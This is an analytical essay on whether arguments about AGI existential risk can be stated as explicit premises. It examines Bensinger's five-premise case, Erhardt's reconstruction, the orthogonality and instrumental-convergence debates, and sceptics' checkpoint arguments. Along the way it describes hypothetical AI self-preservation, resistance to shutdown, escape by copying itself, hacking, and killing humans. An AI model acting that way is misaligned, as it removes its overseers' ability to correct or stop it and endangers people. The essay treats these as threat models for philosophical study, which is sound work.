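# Can Disagreements About AGI Risk Be Reduced to Explicit Assumptions?

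## What is being asked for when someone asks for explicit assumptions?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. AGI risk is the possibility that AGI or its successors kill humanity or permanently remove its control over its future. Informed people disagree widely about how probable this is. Here, "the concerned" are people who assign a high probability to such a catastrophe this century, and "sceptics" are people who assign a low one. The two groups also disagree about how to argue over the risk. Sceptics often ask the concerned to set out their case as explicit assumptions leading to a conclusion, so that anyone who disagrees can point to the step they reject.

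In the spring of 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for "the argument for AGI ruin", preferably one with premises and a conclusion. ("Ruin" here means, roughly, that AGI kills everyone.) He was already familiar with the subject. In an essay on the technological singularity, Chalmers (2016) had distinguished an explosion in machine intelligence from an explosion in machine speed and pointed out that the two are logically independent.

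Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned of extinction by AI for about two decades, took up the question. Erhardt (2023) describes the exchange in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*. Chalmers asked several times how the pieces fitted together. Yudkowsky pointed to lists of considerations, and Chalmers answered that he saw plenty of those "but no clear central chain of reasoning". Chalmers eventually proposed a formulation himself. Erhardt thought they had partly talked past each other, since Chalmers wanted an argument in the style analytic philosophers prefer and Yudkowsky kept supplying the material for one.

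Yudkowsky had already explained why *AGI Ruin* (2022) presents its 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal as a list. In the preamble, he admits that he tried several times to organize the list well and failed, because readers have different ideas of why humanity would survive and each wants a different point answered first. This is a real difficulty when writing for many kinds of reader, but it does not explain why he could not arrange the reasons by which claim supports which. That order is the same for every reader, and it is the one Chalmers wanted.

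Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, gave a different answer in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). He wrote that people who expect ruin have made "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", rather than relying on a "crisp deductive argument". He added that the evidence that weighed most differs from person to person and is hard to draw out accurately. He still wrote down five premises so that people could say which ones they wanted to examine. He published without waiting for his colleagues to endorse the result, so it was his own version and not the canonical statement that Chalmers had asked about.

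### Premises, validity and evidence that accumulates

A premise is a statement that an argument relies on to support its conclusion. If someone says, "The lights in the bakery are off, so it's closed," the stated premise is that the lights are off. The conclusion doesn't follow from that alone. The argument also needs an implicit premise, one the speaker doesn't state, that the bakery is closed whenever its lights are off. Adding this premise makes the argument valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. A valid argument can still have a false premise. During a power cut, for example, the bakers may be selling bread by daylight, which would make the implicit premise false. The argument would then be valid but not sound, since a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true.

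If two people see that a bakery's lights are on but disagree about whether it is open, they usually disagree about an unstated premise, such as whether the lights are on only during opening hours. The main reason to write premises down is to reveal such disagreements.

Claims about future technology are rarely certain, so people assign them credences. If an argument is valid, a person's credence in its conclusion should be at least as high as their credence that all its premises are true. Someone who gives each of five premises 90% should give the conclusion at least 50%, or at least 59% if the premises are independent. These figures are minimums because the conclusion could also be true for reasons the argument leaves out.

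Bensinger was describing support that accumulates from several pieces of evidence. For example, a person might start with a 10% credence in AGI ruin, or odds of 1 to 9, and then meet four pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to turn up if ruin is coming as if it is not. Each piece multiplies the odds by three, so together they raise the odds to 81 to 9, a credence of 90%. If one piece turns out to be worthless, the credence is still 75%. In a chain of premises, by contrast, a single false premise removes all the support the chain gave.

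But the calculation itself assumes a starting credence, a strength for each piece of evidence, and the independence of the four pieces. If the four pieces are actually two observations, each described twice, the odds come to 9 to 9 and the credence to 50%. A case can therefore be non-deductive and still rest on assumptions that its holder could state. Bensinger's reply is a good reason not to expect a short proof, but a weaker reason for not saying which lines of evidence matter most. To justify that omission, he relies on his other remark, that people find those lines hard to recover.

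The same question about independence arises for whole arguments. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lays out ten step by step, with counterarguments to each. If a reader rejects a premise of one argument, how much the other nine add depends on how many of them share that premise.

### Four demands

A person who says "make your assumptions explicit" may be asking for any of these:

1. Show the structure of the argument, that is, which claims support which and how they lead to the conclusion.
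2. Define its terms.
3. List every assumption on which the conclusion depends.
4. Break each disputed premise down into simpler ones until both sides accept the parts or can test them.

Chalmers first asked for the argument's structure. He then asked for the case for each of its premises, especially three of the five. Anyone who answers this second request has begun to break the premises down.

Showing an argument's structure takes some patience but no special insight. Five days after Bensinger's post, Erhardt published a version with sixteen numbered statements grouped into four short arguments. He warned that not every step was deductively valid, and in a note beside one premise he asked whether it was true merely by definition. Such notes are a benefit of the format, because in an essay a writer can pass over a step they are unsure about without comment.

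Bensinger had more trouble with definitions. Instead of "AGI" he used "STEM-level AGI" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), meaning an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. He conceded that the term has no formal definition. A reader asked whether the standard was one human or all of humanity, which percentile of human ability he meant, what the "basic mental machinery" was, and whether the system had to be able to run physical experiments. Bensinger answered that the comparison might be with the top 5% of Americans who hold STEM doctorates and that experiments should count, but he did not know what the machinery consisted of. Another reader objected that no machine could literally steer the world toward a particular state, because it could not hold a detailed description of one. Bensinger replied that he meant steering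 toward any world that meets some criterion, such as containing as much diamond as possible. The reader accepted this looser reading but still objected to the literal one. Neither exchange produced a precise definition, but both gave the participants a clearer idea of what they were discussing.

A definition can also move a disagreement without reducing it. Three of Bensinger's premises begin with "as a strong default". He saw that a critic might grant all three defaults and still deny that together they make ruin very likely. One of his answers was to stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough for that conclusion to follow. The critic must then accept the inference but can doubt the three premises instead, since each is now a stronger claim than it seemed.

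The word "doom" has a similar problem. *Varieties of doom* argues that the word covers quite different outcomes, so a person who stops believing in one shifts their anxiety to another. The paper gives this as a large part of the reason discussion so rarely changes anyone's mind. On this view, asking an opponent for a "p(doom)", a single probability of catastrophe, works as a rhetorical trap only while nobody specifies which catastrophe they mean.

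Nobody can list every assumption an argument depends on. Even the argument about the bakery assumes that the bulbs work, that the speaker is looking at the right building, that the staff do not bake by candlelight, and so on. In practice people state an assumption once somebody doubts it. One reader of Bensinger's post argued that an AI would want to kill humans only if it were confident that it could replace all the human work that keeps it running. Bensinger might say that the words "if they can" in his premise already cover this, but the post did not state it as a separate assumption. Even a careful writer could not list everything the case for ruin depends on. Part of the case is that alignment, the task of giving an AI goals that are safe for people, is very hard, and Bensinger expects many of the difficulties to be ones that nobody is aware of today.

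The last demand, for a breakdown that satisfies both sides, also depends on the other person. Bensinger divided three of his five premises into ten subclaims and linked to further essays under most of them. He knew of no good resource that fully captured MIRI's view on the subclaim that STEM-level AGIs will pursue goals by default, so he offered supporting considerations instead. When the reader pressed him about mental machinery, he said his view came from a "gestalt impression" of how GPT-4's output differed from the work of top scientists, not from a detailed model of how general intelligence works. He could identify where his reasons stopped but could not divide them into smaller parts beyond that point. Whether every premise has such parts is a separate question.

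Someone can therefore meet the demands for structure and definitions in good faith, yet fail to provide a full list or a finished breakdown. Structure and definitions concern what a person means, which they can usually work out alone. A full list would require them to know everything their belief depends on, including what they have never thought to question. A finished breakdown would require parts that a particular opponent will accept. For example, a neighbour who has walked past the bakery every day for ten years can state her argument in two premises and say what she means by "closed", but she may be unable to say why dark windows mean that it is closed, except that they always have. Her experience may be good evidence, though a stranger can inspect little of it.

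### What each side thinks is at stake

The sceptics mainly worry that nobody can check a vague argument. A critic who rebuts one of Yudkowsky's 43 reasons still has 42 left, and without a structure the critic can't tell how many must be rebutted to defeat the conclusion. Vague terms also make a forecast hard to check. Bensinger thinks it very likely that humanity will destroy itself within five years of the invention of STEM-level AGI. He dates that invention to the moment when a developer correctly recognizes that it can build a working system within a year. His forecast is more definite than most of its kind, but two people who disagree about what counts as "basic mental machinery" could look at the same AI system and disagree about whether the five years have begun.

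The practical stakes make the sceptics more impatient. Bensinger describes a dire situation that calls for an extraordinary response, and the people who would bear the burden of that response may reasonably ask for grounds they can inspect.

Defenders have two complaints about the demand. The first is that it has no natural end, because the critic can ask for support for every premise, the support consists of more premises, and asking again takes almost no effort. Bensinger's post is a small example. A request for one argument produced five premises, then ten subclaims, then a comment thread in which readers disputed the subclaims. The second complaint is that the critic may never have to state any premises. A low credence in catastrophe also rests on assumptions, for instance that a dangerous system would give some warning while people could still correct it.

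The other complaint is that critics mistake a style of writing, the numbered list of premises, for rigour. Erhardt likes numbered premises and has written sixteen of them, but he does not think they are always better than an essay. He values them because they are short and force an author to see how ideas fit together. Numbering premises does not make an inference valid, and a careful essay can be as rigorous as a list.

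The format can also misrepresent the belief it is meant to display. Bensinger discussed the "goals" of AI systems mainly because he was writing for Chalmers's audience; he had left goals out of an earlier account of his reasons. His fifth premise is that a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is unlikely before STEM-level AGI arrives. He says this is much stronger than his conclusion requires, since a breakthrough might come and still not be enough. A critic could therefore refute the premise as written by pointing to a single modest breakthrough, without refuting Bensinger's actual view.

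A sceptic can answer that this is a reason to rewrite the premise. Once the premise is written down, anyone can see that it claims too much and propose a weaker one, which is harder to do with an unwritten belief. The complaint that the request never ends is stronger, but it applies to critics who want every assumption listed or who keep asking for each assumption to be split into smaller ones. It has little force against Chalmers, who asked for an argument's structure and then for the case behind its premises.

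## What happens when the AGI-risk argument is written out premise by premise?

### A precedent from 2010

Chalmers wrote out a related argument in *The Singularity* (2010), thirteen years before he asked for the argument for ruin. This is the essay mentioned above, which was later reprinted in an anthology. He thought even a speculative thesis should be set out as premises and a conclusion, because this shows what an opponent has to deny and what they must accept as a result.

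He distinguished three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. *Equivalence:* There will be AI before long.
2. *Extension:* If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
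3. *Amplification:* If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The premises imply that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", which covers events such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Chalmers deliberately defined defeaters narrowly, because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevents a singularity counted as one.

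He then argued for each premise separately. For equivalence, one of his arguments is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI. For extension, he argued that people will probably create AI by a method they can keep improving, such as machine learning. Human reproduction isn't such a method, because it produces human-level intelligence but parents can't get better at it in a way that produces geniuses.

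To argue for amplification, he imagined each generation of machines designing a more intelligent successor. The argument depends on what he called the most crucial assumption, the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggested that this might fail if a 10% gain in intelligence led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Gains that keep halving add up to about 21%, however many generations there are, which is far short of superintelligence.

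Chalmers expected some readers to object that intelligence is not a single measurable thing, so he rewrote the argument without the word. The new version assumes that some ability, perhaps programming, helps in creating systems that have even more of it, and that another ability people care about increases along with it. A critic who rejects the concept of intelligence has to deny one of these two assumptions to reject the new version.

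### Bensinger's five premises

Chalmers's conclusion is about how capable machines will become. An argument for ruin also needs premises about what the machines will want and whether anyone will stop them. Bensinger set these out in 2023:

1. Without alignment breakthroughs, the strong default is that a STEM-level AGI will want to kill all humans if it can, provided that it understands its situation and does not value human survival for its own sake.
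2. Without alignment breakthroughs, the strong default is that STEM-level AGIs will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, the strong default is that developers will scale up early STEM-level AGIs until these understand their situation and could kill all humans.
4. If it is very likely that neither kind of breakthrough will come before STEM-level AGI, then, given premises 1 to 3, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
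5. It is very likely that neither kind of breakthrough will come before STEM-level AGI.

The argument's conclusion is that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans. Its premises about what AGIs will want and value are divided into seven subclaims. Two of them mention a "pivotal act", which here means using an AGI to prevent other AGIs from destroying the world.

| | Subclaim |
|---|---|
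| 1a | As a strong default, STEM-level AGIs will behave as if they had goals, steering the world competently toward particular states. |
| 1b | Most goals that do not include human welfare favour killing all humans if a cheap and reliable way turns up. |
| 1c | It is very hard to remove such incentives from an AGI that is capable of a pivotal act. |
| 2a | If nobody tries to align them, AGIs will almost certainly not share human values. |
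| 2b | Giving one of the first STEM-level AGIs all of our core values is close to impossible. |
| 2c | Giving it just enough of them to prevent a catastrophe is also hard. |
| 2d | Getting it to want to carry out a pivotal act, and to do so safely, is hard too. |

Subclaim 1b is a strong form of *instrumental convergence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Bensinger points out that he needs a stronger, "catastrophic" version of the thesis, in which a wide variety of goals favour strategies that kill everyone.

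The subclaims also apply to different developers. If 1a and 1b are true, the least careful developers will probably build something dangerous. Subclaim 1c implies that even the most careful ones will fail, which Bensinger acknowledges is a much stronger claim. He links the two groups in his support for premise 3, where he argues that some early developers will be able to build an AGI that can overpower humanity, that many others will soon be able to do the same, and that at least one of them will do it. The first of these steps depends on an unstated assumption about how suddenly capability will jump.

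Premise 5 has the least written support, although it was one of the three Chalmers asked about. MIRI had never published a central argument for it. Bensinger explained that his colleagues were more interested in changing the situation than in describing it.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument is valid because of premise 4, the claim that the other premises are enough to establish the conclusion. Anyone can make an argument valid by adding such a premise, but doing so is still useful. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends it for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In one of its examples, three subclaims entail their conclusion only when a side-claim connects them to it. Writing the side-claim down encourages people to look for ways it could be false.

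Whether premise 4 is true depends on what "strong default" means, though Bensinger thought the premise fairly obvious at a glance. The argument can be read as a chain of four claims: no breakthrough comes in time, early AGIs do not value human survival, they become able to kill everyone, and AGIs like this want to do so and succeed. If "strong default" means that each claim is 90% likely given the ones before it, all four together are about 66% likely, which few people would call "very likely". For the conclusion to be 90% likely, each claim would have to be about 97.4% likely.

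But "strong default" could also describe how often something happens. For example, nine in ten AGIs might fit each description, with the exceptions scattered at random. Premise 4 is then much more likely to be true, because many developers will have AGI and a single dangerous system is enough. If no breakthrough comes, each system has a 73% chance of being dangerous, and the chance that at least one of three systems is dangerous is 98%. Bensinger's wording allows both readings. A critic who has the first reading in mind can find premise 4 plainly false while a defender who has the second in mind finds it obviously true, even if they agree about everything else.

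### What the readers' questions uncovered

As described above, readers found "STEM-level AGI" ambiguous, and Bensinger answered partly from an overall impression of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One reader asked whether a human counts as a STEM-level general intelligence, because if so, humans should already be able to carry out a pivotal act. Bensinger agreed that at least some humans qualify. He replied that the weakest STEM-level AGIs could not carry out a pivotal act either, but that much more powerful systems would follow within a few years. So the danger he has in mind comes mostly from rapid progress after the STEM-level threshold, and a reader could accept his definition and still doubt that progress.

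In a footnote, Bensinger offers a clearer definition: AI that can match smart humans across all the work of one hard science. This is easier to test, but the argument then also has to assume that a system which can do all the work of one science will be able to learn the others. He expects this and states it as another strong default.

Another reader complained that premise 3 combines two unrelated abilities, understanding one's situation and being able to kill everyone. They also doubted that an AI could move from influencing people online to controlling physical systems without a long period of trial and error. Someone replied that humans took over most of the planet's environments within millennia, without first evolving bodies suited to them, and that computers work far faster. Neither settled how much experimenting an AGI would need, a question that premise 3 left implicit.

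### Erhardt's sixteen steps

Erhardt organised his version around utility functions, which are rules that score possible outcomes by how much an agent wants them. He also refers to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting them in many small steps to reduce their errors.

| Steps | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A powerful AI will move the world a long way toward whatever its utility function favours. If alignment fails, that function is hostile to human values. | If alignment fails, the world will become much more hostile to human values. |
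| 4–9 | Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, so an unreliable way of choosing one will most likely produce a hostile one. Developers will use gradient descent, which is unreliable. | AI will most likely have a hostile utility function. |
| 10–13 | How far an agent can satisfy its utility function typically depends on resources, and resources are limited, so different functions compete. | Most possible utility functions are hostile to human values. |
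| 14–16 | Natural selection was unreliable: it gave humans various substitute goals instead of the goal of spreading their genes. Gradient descent is similar. | Gradient descent is unreliable. |

This version leaves out much of Bensinger's premises 3 and 5. It assumes that the AI will be powerful and that nobody will correct it in time.

The claim that most possible utility functions are hostile is the weakest part of the argument. The steps meant to support it show only that agents with different utility functions compete for resources. Two neighbours who want to plant different things in a shared garden are hostile in that sense, but they are unlikely to kill each other over it. The argument for ruin requires a more dangerous kind of hostility. The word "most" is also a problem, because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and nobody can say what share of them is hostile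 without first deciding how to count them.

Even if most possible functions are hostile, it does not follow that an unreliable process will probably choose a hostile one. A postman who often puts letters through the wrong door is unreliable, but most of his mistakes end up in the right street, even though nearly all addresses are elsewhere. Erhardt's inference assumes either that gradient descent's mistakes are spread over all possible functions or that small mistakes are as bad as large ones. Bensinger cites an argument for the second assumption, which is that human values have many parts and that getting any of a large number of them wrong would destroy almost everything of value in the future. This might repair the inference, but it is a large claim and isn't among the sixteen premises.

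The comparison with natural selection is weak for a different reason. It draws a general lesson from a single case, and the two processes are alike only in some respects. Erhardt had doubts about it too, and wrote "Argument from analogy?" in the heading. The concerned emphasise the differences when making another argument. For example, a passage that Bensinger quotes lists several ways in which evolution differs from this kind of training, to show that AIs are less likely than evolved aliens to care about others. Both arguments can be right, since two processes can resemble each other in one way and differ in another. But the comparison works only if there is reason to think that the two are alike in how often they miss their target, and step 15 includes only the claim that they are similar.

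### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) reduced what they call the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI is an existential risk. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

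They argue that the premise about control uses "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, which covers the full range of human mental abilities and more. The orthogonality thesis uses it to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill in finding the means to a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word in this way is not valid.

Müller and Cannon then tried using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because generally intelligent beings such as humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. If both concern instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see where the danger comes from. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and recognise, for example, that it can't win if somebody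 switches it off. It is unclear why a system capable of that reasoning would never question whether winning matters.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary superintelligent Go player. Those who warn of catastrophe suppose that the player could work out that bribery, staying switched on and killing all humans would each help it win. They also seem to suppose that it could never work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

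Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing humans is bad, since humans can, but considering a claim does not mean coming to believe it. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" means bad for the agent's own goal, then the claim that killing humans is bad in itself is also false for an agent that cares only about Go. Similarly, an AI that wants paperclips and considers protecting ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its goal.

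Häggström saw that this depends on what "bad" means. If there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them, then the AI would give up its goal of making paperclips. He doubted that all three conditions hold but admitted that his reply was somewhat circular, because he had assumed that an agent can have a fixed final goal. He concluded that the possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe without making it zero. His own estimate for the next hundred years was around 10%.

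One of the authors posted the paper for discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. A reader objected that hardly anyone believes a superintelligence *would* certainly be out of control, only that it *could* be. The authors replied that they had meant "definitely", but that the argument perhaps did not require this and would then take a different form. Another reader offered a counterexample, AIXI-tl, a mathematically defined superintelligent agent that never changes its goal and is far too computationally demanding to build. The paper had already noted that agents of this type cannot revise their goals. Such agents show that a powerful agent need not reflect on its goals, but they do not show what would happen if it did.

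More importantly, several readers pointed out that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not beliefs. An AI could discover that making paperclips is wrong and go on making them. If that is possible, "intelligence" can have the same broad meaning in both premises, and the charge of equivocation fails. Müller and Cannon had considered a similar repair and objected that it adds the premise that one can understand what is right without any motive to do it. They were correct that this is a premise, and philosophers have argued about it since at least Hume and Kant. The reply therefore removes the ambiguity in "intelligence" but depends on a disputed claim in ethics.

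The two-premise version has another gap: the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but the size of the risk depends on which are likely. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, people slip from the modest claim about possibility to the ambitious one about likelihood, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Erhardt's argument at least has steps where a reader can see this move.

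### The sceptics' arguments in the same form

The demand for premises applies to sceptics as well. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Zoellner asked people worried about AI doom for a one- or two-sentence argument using only claims that were self-evident or backed by evidence. One reader agreed that the existing arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but said the arguments for survival were no better.

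Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote out three sceptical arguments that had appeared mostly in interviews and opinion pieces. Only one of them directly concerns whether people could prevent a catastrophe. They call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, its development would have to pass several checkpoints.
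2. These include the decision to build it, the surrender of control over the resources it needs, full automation of the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint they encounter, humans have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

The conclusion is that humans can prevent the threat by making the right decisions along the way.

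The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Swoboda and colleagues think this premise fails for every checkpoint after the superintelligence exists, because such a system could earn money on the financial markets, break into military networks and store copies of itself around the world before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the decision not to build it more promising, but this checkpoint implicitly assumes that people will recognise when they are about to build something dangerous and that they will cooperate to prevent it. Developers have found it hard to predict which abilities new models will have. No leading lab joined the six-month pause that the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. This is weak evidence about what labs would do in an emergency, because it is only one refusal, made when the danger was still hypothetical.

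This reconstruction helps both sides. It shows sceptics that the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, since people who can prevent a disaster may still fail to do so. To justify a low credence in catastrophe, sceptics must also claim that people will probably use their opportunities to prevent it. The reconstruction also shows people worried about AGI what they assume in their rebuttal. Swoboda and colleagues dismiss the later checkpoints by relying on a definition of superintelligence as far better than humans at almost everything, including persuasion and planning. This does not answer a sceptic who expects people to deal with weaker systems for years beforehand.

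Another reconstruction, the Argument from Human Frailty, starts from the premise that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as recklessness or poor judgement. If a defender attributes every counterexample to another human failing, the premise becomes true of any harm from any technology and no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Chalmers avoided this kind of triviality by keeping his "defeaters" narrow. The remaining argument, that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI already causes, has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is, even if it is true.

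### The premises still in dispute

Writing the argument out made it easier to agree on what needs proof, most clearly in the case of instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI depends on a strong version of the thesis, and that the thesis's leading defences do not establish that version. Bensinger had already written that his argument needed more than the ordinary thesis. The critic and the defender therefore agree about which claim matters, but not about whether anyone has shown it to be true.

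*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a similar gap in a narrower argument. Self-preservation may be useful for many goals, but concluding that AI will be catastrophically difficult to shut down requires strong additional premises. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as holding only under certain conditions, and tests for it. A second AI model scores a model's answers on six kinds of task, based on the drives the thesis predicts. The test measures what a model writes, so it is at most indirect evidence about what a far more capable model would do.

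The orthogonality thesis is also disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario treats intelligence and values as completely separate. Bensinger cites the thesis in support of 2a, the claim that AGIs will not share human values unless somebody tries to align them. A reader who rejects the thesis would want other grounds for 2a, and Bensinger offers some, such as the many accidents of history that shaped human values.

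*The Veto Variable* (2026) contains the most precise exchange about convergence. It reports Gallow's argument that randomly picked desires would bias an agent toward particular choices but not guarantee them. The paper replies that desires need not be picked at random, and that an early shutdown makes success less likely for any goal that takes time to achieve. But it concedes that this establishes an incentive and not a prediction, because it doesn't show how strong the incentive is. Subclaim 1b requires an incentive strong enough, for most goals, to favour killing everyone.

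## Can every premise be broken down into simpler ones?

In early 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that a 70% or 80% probability of AI catastrophe within our lifetimes was "probably just incorrect". Bensinger disagreed in the comments. He offered two general considerations about software and said it was "quite easy to reach extremely dire forecasts about AGI".

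One commenter replied that claims about software in general could not establish that AI will kill everyone, because they would apply just as well to PowerPoint. Bensinger agreed that he had left out his assumptions that general intelligence is very powerful, that people can automate it, and that it isn't friendly by default. The commenter then asked what "general intelligence is very powerful" meant.

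Bensinger answered at length. By general intelligence he meant whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and advanced mathematics, although evolution never selected for either. By "powerful" he meant, in part, that science is powerful, and that mastering all the sciences at once is worth more than the sum of their separate effects, since a discovery in one field leads to discoveries in others. He also meant that AI would far surpass human scientists as soon as it matched them, or very soon after. Among his many reasons were that evolution has had little time to adapt the brain to science, that people can barely do arithmetic in their heads, and that software can use more computing power as it becomes available. Another was that AI went within a year from losing to the weakest professional Go players to beating the strongest.

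So a premise that sounded like a slogan had parts, and Bensinger could list them when asked. He reused most of them that April in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*.

Another commenter noticed that Bensinger's point about "extremely novel software" seemed to rely on an unstated premise that capability would jump sharply just before AGI. If AI improves in small steps, each system resembles the last and developers get some practice. Bensinger answered that he would be quite surprised if all the core ideas behind the first AGI were more than six years old. He was more confident that there would be "click" moments, when many abilities suddenly come together.

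He then argued that people can go on adding unstated assumptions to an argument indefinitely. For example, he had also not stated that intelligence is a property of matter rather than of souls that God gives to certain species, or that AGI isn't thousands of years away. He wrote that the choice of which assumptions to include depends on the conversation, and that no level of detail is objectively correct.

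The commenter agreed that demanding a full list would be unreasonable, and objected only that the argument relied on one assumption, the jump, which people in AI safety dispute much more than the others. The commenter therefore thought that dire forecasts, at least those of 90% or more, were not so easy to reach.

### Which assumptions are worth stating?

Bensinger and the commenter can both be right. No list of assumptions suits every reader, but for any two people, some assumptions explain more of their disagreement than others.

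Suppose a concerned person and a sceptic agree that catastrophe is 80% likely if there is a jump and 20% likely if there isn't. The concerned person thinks a jump is 90% likely, and the sceptic thinks it is 20% likely. Their credences in catastrophe are then 74% and 32%. The 42-point gap is the difference between their credences in the jump (70 points) multiplied by the difference the jump makes to the risk (60 points).

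They agree about souls, so that premise explains none of the gap, even though the whole argument would fail without it. A premise they completely disagree about would also explain none of the gap if the risk were the same whether or not the premise were true. The commenter was in effect considering both how much the argument depends on the assumption and how many informed people reject it. Real disputes are more complicated because the two people may also disagree about how dangerous a jump would be.

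A critic who finds an unstated assumption should check whether the arguer believes it or the argument only needs it. In *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, Davson-Galle (1992) imagines that Jack wants Mary punished because she was holding Tom's wallet and stealing is illegal. Jack believes, without saying so, that holding the wallet shows that she stole it. Davson-Galle calls this a biographical assumption. The argument also needs a logical assumption, that illegal acts deserve punishment, which Jack may never have considered. A critic has to persuade him that his argument needs this claim before she can usefully attack it.

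Conversely, a person may be more confident of a conclusion because of a belief that their argument doesn't need. A critic who refutes that belief learns something about the person but doesn't refute the argument.

### The hidden jump in capability

This possibility already came up in 2022, in the comments on Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons. One commenter complained that the list made large disagreements hard to express, because many points were obviously true and others described the same problem in different words. The commenter thought several points were "lethal" only because of a hidden assumption that there is a sharp break between weak AI systems, which won't kill anyone but can't help with alignment, and strong ones, which could help but will kill everyone by default. The commenter thought there would probably be useful systems in between.

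A defender of the list replied that they did expect a sharp break, but that Yudkowsky's argument requires only that AI become dangerous before it becomes useful enough to prevent a disaster. That could be true even if progress is perfectly smooth.

For example, suppose that on an imaginary scale of capability, AI becomes useful enough at 60 and dangerous at 80. If capability rises by 10 points a year, people have two years to use AI that is useful enough but not yet dangerous. If it rises by 10 points a month, they have two months. But if AI becomes dangerous at 60 and useful enough only at 80, there is no such period, however slow progress is.

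The defender therefore asked critics to name something an AI could do to save the world before it became dangerous. The two sides could then find out whether they disagreed about how useful the example was or how dangerous it was. This is a good way to break down a premise, because people can study each question without first settling the other. However, a sceptic might reject the demand for a single world-saving act, because smooth progress could also help if slightly dangerous systems caused accidents that people survived and learned from.

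The word "jump" also covers several claims. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay that traces many disagreements about AI safety to intuitions about jumps, distinguishes a true step from a very steep curve that looks like a step from a distance. One reader replied that real progress is never literally continuous, because nobody builds an AI for every point on the curve between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two successive OpenAI language models. The reader concluded that the useful question is how large the steps are.

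AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump by how many years of earlier progress it contains. By this measure, large jumps in an existing trend seem quite rare. The measure doesn't suit quantities that start at zero, which AI Impacts treats separately. For example, there were no Xootr scooters at all until the manufacturer built the first one, and that single scooter counts as infinitely many years of progress.

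The arrival of AGI can be described as a jump or as gradual progress. The number of systems that can do any scientist's job goes from zero to one on a particular day, even if the share of scientific tasks that AI can do has been growing steadily for years. Two people could therefore predict the same events and still disagree about whether there will be a jump.

The timing of a supposed jump also matters. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is known for expecting a gradual transition. But as Bensinger understood him in 2023, Christiano expected decades to pass between GPT-4 and AI that matches human scientists, and little time between that and superintelligence. If Bensinger was right, he and Christiano disagreed mostly about what happens before AI matches human scientists and much less about what happens afterward. A critic who wrote down only "there will be a sudden jump" would have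 missed that distinction.

### Where reasons run out

Lewis Carroll wrote a well-known joke about adding premises indefinitely. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), Achilles shows the Tortoise a short argument from geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

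The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but asks why he must then accept Z. Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, Achilles is still adding premises.

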